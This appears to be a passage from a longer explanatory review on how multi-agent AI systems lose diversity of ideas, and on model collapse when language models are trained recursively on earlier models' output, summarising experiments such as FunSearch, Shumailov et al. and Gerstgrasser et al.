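Agents may be worse than people at choosing whom to follow. In one experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 chances to hand a task to one of two other agents, one of which was better. In many of the 30 runs, it settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and almost never tried the other again. The followers in Baten's experiment also settled early, but mostly on the more original sources. The comparison is loose, because those followers had seen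 everyone's ideas before choosing, whereas the agent had to learn from experience.

Sharing can also help agents. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated world, agents built long chains of inventions only when they could open and extend what others had made. The chains stayed short when agents could only send messages. An agent may learn from a message that a tool exists without getting enough detail to improve it.

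*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI systems, notes that many of the messages agents send one another are redundant and can be cut with little loss. A group might therefore do well to share finished work and exchange fewer messages.

### Copies of one model

The human experiments are based on the assumption that people who work apart will do different things. In the remedy game, three pairs choosing at random would all take the same path only a quarter of the time. If the pairs were instead copies of a model that chose the first path 90% of the time, all three would take the same path 73% of the time, and keeping them apart would usually achieve nothing.

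Agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. If three doctors trained in different countries independently suspect the same rare disease, a patient has good reason to take it seriously, but three copies of one model could all suggest that disease because of the same mistake.

Researchers can make copies of a model differ by giving them different information or different starting points, as He and colleagues did with random first guesses. Personas seem less dependable. When Kong and colleagues gave each agent a long biography of a different scholar, such as the economist Herbert Simon or the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the conversations became no more varied.

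Different models are a more promising source of variety. The conversations that Kong and colleagues recorded became less varied, but each model's conversations stayed recognisable. Over 1,000 rounds, a classifier choosing among five models gave the correct one an average probability of 97% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 99% for Claude Sonnet 5. Separate conversations by different models might therefore be more varied as a group than the same number by copies of one model. Kong and colleagues ran a different test, in which they put different models into the same conversation, and they describe that comparison as exploratory.

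### Separate islands and an outside score

Evolutionary search is another way to make copies of a model work on different things. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in late 2023, looks for computer programs that solve mathematical problems. It keeps separate populations of programs, called islands. At each step, it picks programs from one island, shows them to a language model and asks for a better version. It then runs and scores the new program, and adds it to the same island if the program works.

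FunSearch uses the same model on every island but gives it different programs on each, so small chance differences can grow into different approaches. Every few hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Like the visits between pairs in the remedy game, this spreads successes but also destroys whatever was different about the cleared islands.

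FunSearch found a cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions that was larger than any mathematicians had known. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also uses islands and can rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method required. These successes don't show how much the islands contributed, because both systems also made a great many attempts and could check every one.

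The outside score probably matters at least as much as the separation. When agents only discuss ideas, they may take agreement as a sign that an idea is good, as Chen and colleagues suspect theirs did. FunSearch can keep a strange program because it works and throw out nonsense, whereas the reward for being different in Kong's experiment did not filter out nonsense.

But a research proposal has no such score until somebody runs the experiment. If a developer used an AI judge instead, every island would evolve towards whatever that one judge rates highly. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave its highest ratings for quality and novelty to the groups whose proposals were most alike.

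## AI models trained on the output of other models

The range of ideas can also narrow from one generation of AI models to the next. People publish text that a model wrote, and developers collect it along with other web text to train a later model. If the earlier model wrote about castles too often, the later model's training data will contain too much text about castles. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. Model collapse changes what the models have learned, whereas the AI agents in long conversations repeated themselves without retraining.

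### Copies of copies

Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the lengths of 100 real folk tales, draws 100 new lengths from that curve, fits a second curve to those, and so on. The width of each curve depends on its variance, the average squared distance from the middle.

The program doesn't know the true middle of the old curve, so it measures distances from the average of its 100 samples. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the new curve tends to be too narrow. If the program uses the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides the sum of the squared distances by the number of samples n, the expected variance after t rounds is

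σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ,

where σ² is the variance of the first curve. With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 a round and is 37% of the original after 100 rounds.

Most runs end up narrower than that, because a few unusually wide curves raise the average. The typical run keeps only about 13% of its variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance keeps its expected value constant, but the typical run still falls to about 36%, because a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves the variance 4% lower. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore warns that an average over many runs can hide a loss of diversity that is very likely in any one of them.

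The same factor applies to separate ideas. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that if each model perfectly copies the proportions in its training sample, the chance that two of its ideas differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. The same rule describes people who copy one another at random, and geneticists use it for gene variants in small populations.

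Rare ideas disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. An idea that makes up 10% of a model's output has a 0.003% chance of being absent from 100 samples, while one that makes up 1% has a 37% chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a die that shows no twos in ten rolls. If you reweight the die to match those rolls, it will never show a two again.

With more data, words take much longer to disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's output. According to a formula in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), a word that occurs once in a large original text has about a 2% chance of surviving 100 rounds of this training. A word that occurs 50 times has about a 62% chance, and one that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive.

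### The first experiments on language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue passages from those articles and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations.

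The researchers measured accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34 on real articles. When later rounds of training included none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text each round.

One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled but recognisable passage on church architecture. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

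This is a clear loss of accuracy, but the effect on variety is mixed. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, and also some text that it would never have produced. A measure that ignores quality could count the blue-tailed jackrabbits as added variety. The method may also have exaggerated the narrowing, because the program searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random.

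### Keeping the original data

In that experiment's harsher version, each new dataset replaced the last. Developers don't delete the old web whenever they release a model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, later models predicted the original kind of story less well. When the new stories joined the old ones, accuracy stayed the same or improved. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this tests whether keeping the first dataset helps, not whether human writing has some special value.)

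The researchers also proved a limit on the error for a simple model that fits a line to data. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate instead, the newest data make up 1/i of the pool in round i and add at most 1/i² as much error as the first round did. The total error is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error.

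Accumulation also gives later models more data, but more data alone doesn't keep the error bounded. If developers replace the old data with ever larger sets of new output, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

| Models trained so far | Same amount of new data replaces old | Growing amount of new data replaces old | New data join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
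| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.64 |

Keeping old data also protects variety if models copy perfectly. If 100 original ideas stay in the pool and each model adds 100 more, the chance that two ideas in the pool differ falls by less than 1% in total, however many rounds follow. But real models don't copy perfectly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces, and the generated faces became less varied even when old data was kept. They still differed in major features such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The bound on error in the line-fitting model therefore doesn't guarantee that unusual features will survive in every kind of model.

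### How much of a threat it is

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 earlier papers. Some concern accuracy, such as an error that grows without limit, and others concern variety, such as the disappearance of rare cases. Two researchers could therefore agree on the results of an experiment and disagree about whether the model had collapsed.

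Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic loss of accuracy unlikely, because developers keep old data, add new data and get better at filtering it. They expect models to lose some rare material, but say nobody knows how much or how fast. They also calculate that if models only copied samples, collapse to a single output would be so slow with today's datasets that people could train trillions of models before noticing it begin. A rare dialect could vanish from the models' output long before total collapse.

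Gilestro's calculations show that a model can lose rare ideas even when overall variety survives. If each round of training adds m real samples to a much larger number of copied ones, the chance that two randomly chosen ideas differ settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its value in the real data. One real sample per round preserves two-thirds of the variety and ten preserve 95%, whether the model also learns from a thousand copied samples or a million. But an idea that makes up one in 10,000 real samples needs about 10,000 of them each round to have a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

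These figures are for perfect copiers. Gilestro tested a network that drew handwritten digits. Without real data, 30 kinds of digit shrank to one in 15 rounds. The network lost variety faster than a perfect copier would because it concentrated on the most common kinds. Including about 10% real data preserved all 30.

Accuracy can be harder to protect than variety. A model can produce nearly the full range of ideas and still get their proportions or details slightly wrong. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% AI-made data in the training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows.

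### Choosing what the next model learns

Developers rarely train on everything a model generates. They may keep only code that runs, for example, or answers that another model rates highly. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image model that had learned from 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly unless an outside checker rejected poor images, in which case they became about as clear as those from a model trained on 60,000 real ones.

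The checker helps because it adds information that the model lacks, but it also limits how much the model can improve. Yi and colleagues proved in a simple setting that repeated retraining eventually makes the model match the information in the checker, including its errors. A stricter checker changes how quickly this happens but not the final result.

Selection can narrow ideas much faster than random sampling does. Suppose half of a model's ideas for toys are castles and half are boats, and a judge accepts castles twice as often. If each new model produces castles and boats in the same proportions as the accepted ideas it was trained on, castles outnumber boats by 2 to 1 after one round and by 32 to 1 after five. Without a judge, randomly sampling 100 ideas each round would remove only about 5% of the variety over five rounds.

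If a second judge prefers boats just as strongly and each judge chooses half of the training data, the two toys stay equally common. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, under certain conditions, selecting data by several different standards can preserve variety even without new real data. Their result is theoretical, and having several judges would not help if they had all learned the same tastes.

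### Many models and a common pool

A model's output on the open web can enter the training data of its competitors as well as its successors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) tested the effect of this on three copies of a small model. Each copy was first trained on a different set of questions, two on science and one on mathematics, and later also on a pool of text generated by all three. The models got better at one another's subjects, but their performance became more alike.

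Suppose one model learns the first village's folk tales and another learns the second's. Half of each model's later training data then comes from a pool of both models' output, and the other half from its own village. If they copy perfectly, each ends up telling its own village's tales three-quarters of the time and the other village's a quarter of the time. Each model has a wider range than before and the two are more alike, but the pool is as varied as it was. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyse larger networks and also find that learning from one another's output shrinks the differences between models. How much the differences shrink depends on which models learn from which and how much real data each has.

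A population of models may stay accurate longer than a single model. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output and divided it again. The single model was best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the best average accuracy. The group of 16 started badly but improved.

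Hodel and West measured how well each model predicted real text, so their results don't show whether the larger groups wrote about a wider range of things. Dividing the data meant that each model trained on less of the harmful output, which may explain part of the benefit. Replacing 10% of the output with real text helped the single model most and reduced its disadvantage. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026), mixing text from several models slowed the loss of accuracy slightly when all the training data came from AI, but made no difference when only half of it did.

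Models can become alike more directly by learning from the same teacher model. Wei and colleagues give the examples of Orca, which learned from answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3, which relied heavily on text from larger models. Suppose two student models each take half their ideas from a teacher that suggests a castle 80% of the time, and the other half from real data with no castles. Each student will suggest a castle 40% of the time, so if they answer independently, both will suggest one 16% of the time. If they had different teachers with no ideas in common, they would never both suggest a castle.

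Training one student model on the blended output of many teacher models doesn't necessarily preserve rare ideas. Suppose only one of ten teachers ever produces an idea, and does so once in 1,000 answers. If the student is trained on 100 answers, the idea has about a 1% chance of appearing in them, whether they come from one teacher picked at random or equally from all ten. Blending ensures that the teacher with the idea is included, but that teacher then supplies only 10 of the 100 answers. Gilestro finds that keeping specialist models separate, and sending each question to the right one, can preserve abilities that averaging the models would dilute.

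### Loss and invention among people

People also learn from one another's output, and their culture hasn't collapsed. In laboratory experiments, one person learns an artificial language, the next learns from what that person produces, and so on down a chain. The languages become simpler and more regular, but they can lose useful distinctions unless people also have to use them to communicate.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for the same pattern in two language models over ten rounds of retraining. Rare forms disappeared first. A score for how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose to 0.47 over three rounds, then fell to 0.31. Keeping only the 70% of passages that another model rated clearest and most usable in each round prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not. This supports the idea that a language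 needs to be useful, as well as learnable, to keep its structure.

Human culture also gains ideas as it loses them. If 100 people copy ideas from one another at random, except that one of them invents a new idea each round, the chance that two people hold different ideas settles at about two-thirds instead of falling to zero. The arithmetic is the same when a model gets one real sample each round, but real data can bring back a lost idea, while invention usually replaces it with a different one. A village could therefore always have many tales yet eventually lose all the ones its founders told.

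People can also check what they learn against the world. A fisher who learns to make a bad hook will catch fewer fish and so has a reason to change it. Models can have a similar check, as when FunSearch runs the programs it writes, but a model that only imitates earlier text has none. On the open web, people do some of the checking. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that AI text lasts in a community only if people or institutions choose to keep it. The simplest laboratory loops leave out this selection.

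### Models in public use

The first half of the loop is well established outside the laboratory. AI-influenced text has entered the public record, and some developers deliberately train on AI output. But Vu and colleagues note that companies have disclosed much less about their training data since 2023, which makes it harder to trace what newer models learned from.

There is no comparable evidence that training on AI output has made leading models less accurate. They have continued to improve as AI text has spread. Better methods and more computing power could be hiding some damage, but the general breakdown that early experiments seemed to predict has not happened.

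A loss of variety is more plausible, but its cause is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues found that individual models became more repetitive between 2024 and 2026, which could result from training on AI text or on people's preferences. The clearest case is the Think version of Olmo 3, which lost most of its diversity when it was trained to imitate other models. But that was one round of deliberate training, not the gradual effect of AI text on the web. To measure that effect, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with recent AI text and one with an equal amount of human text, and compare the range of their answers.
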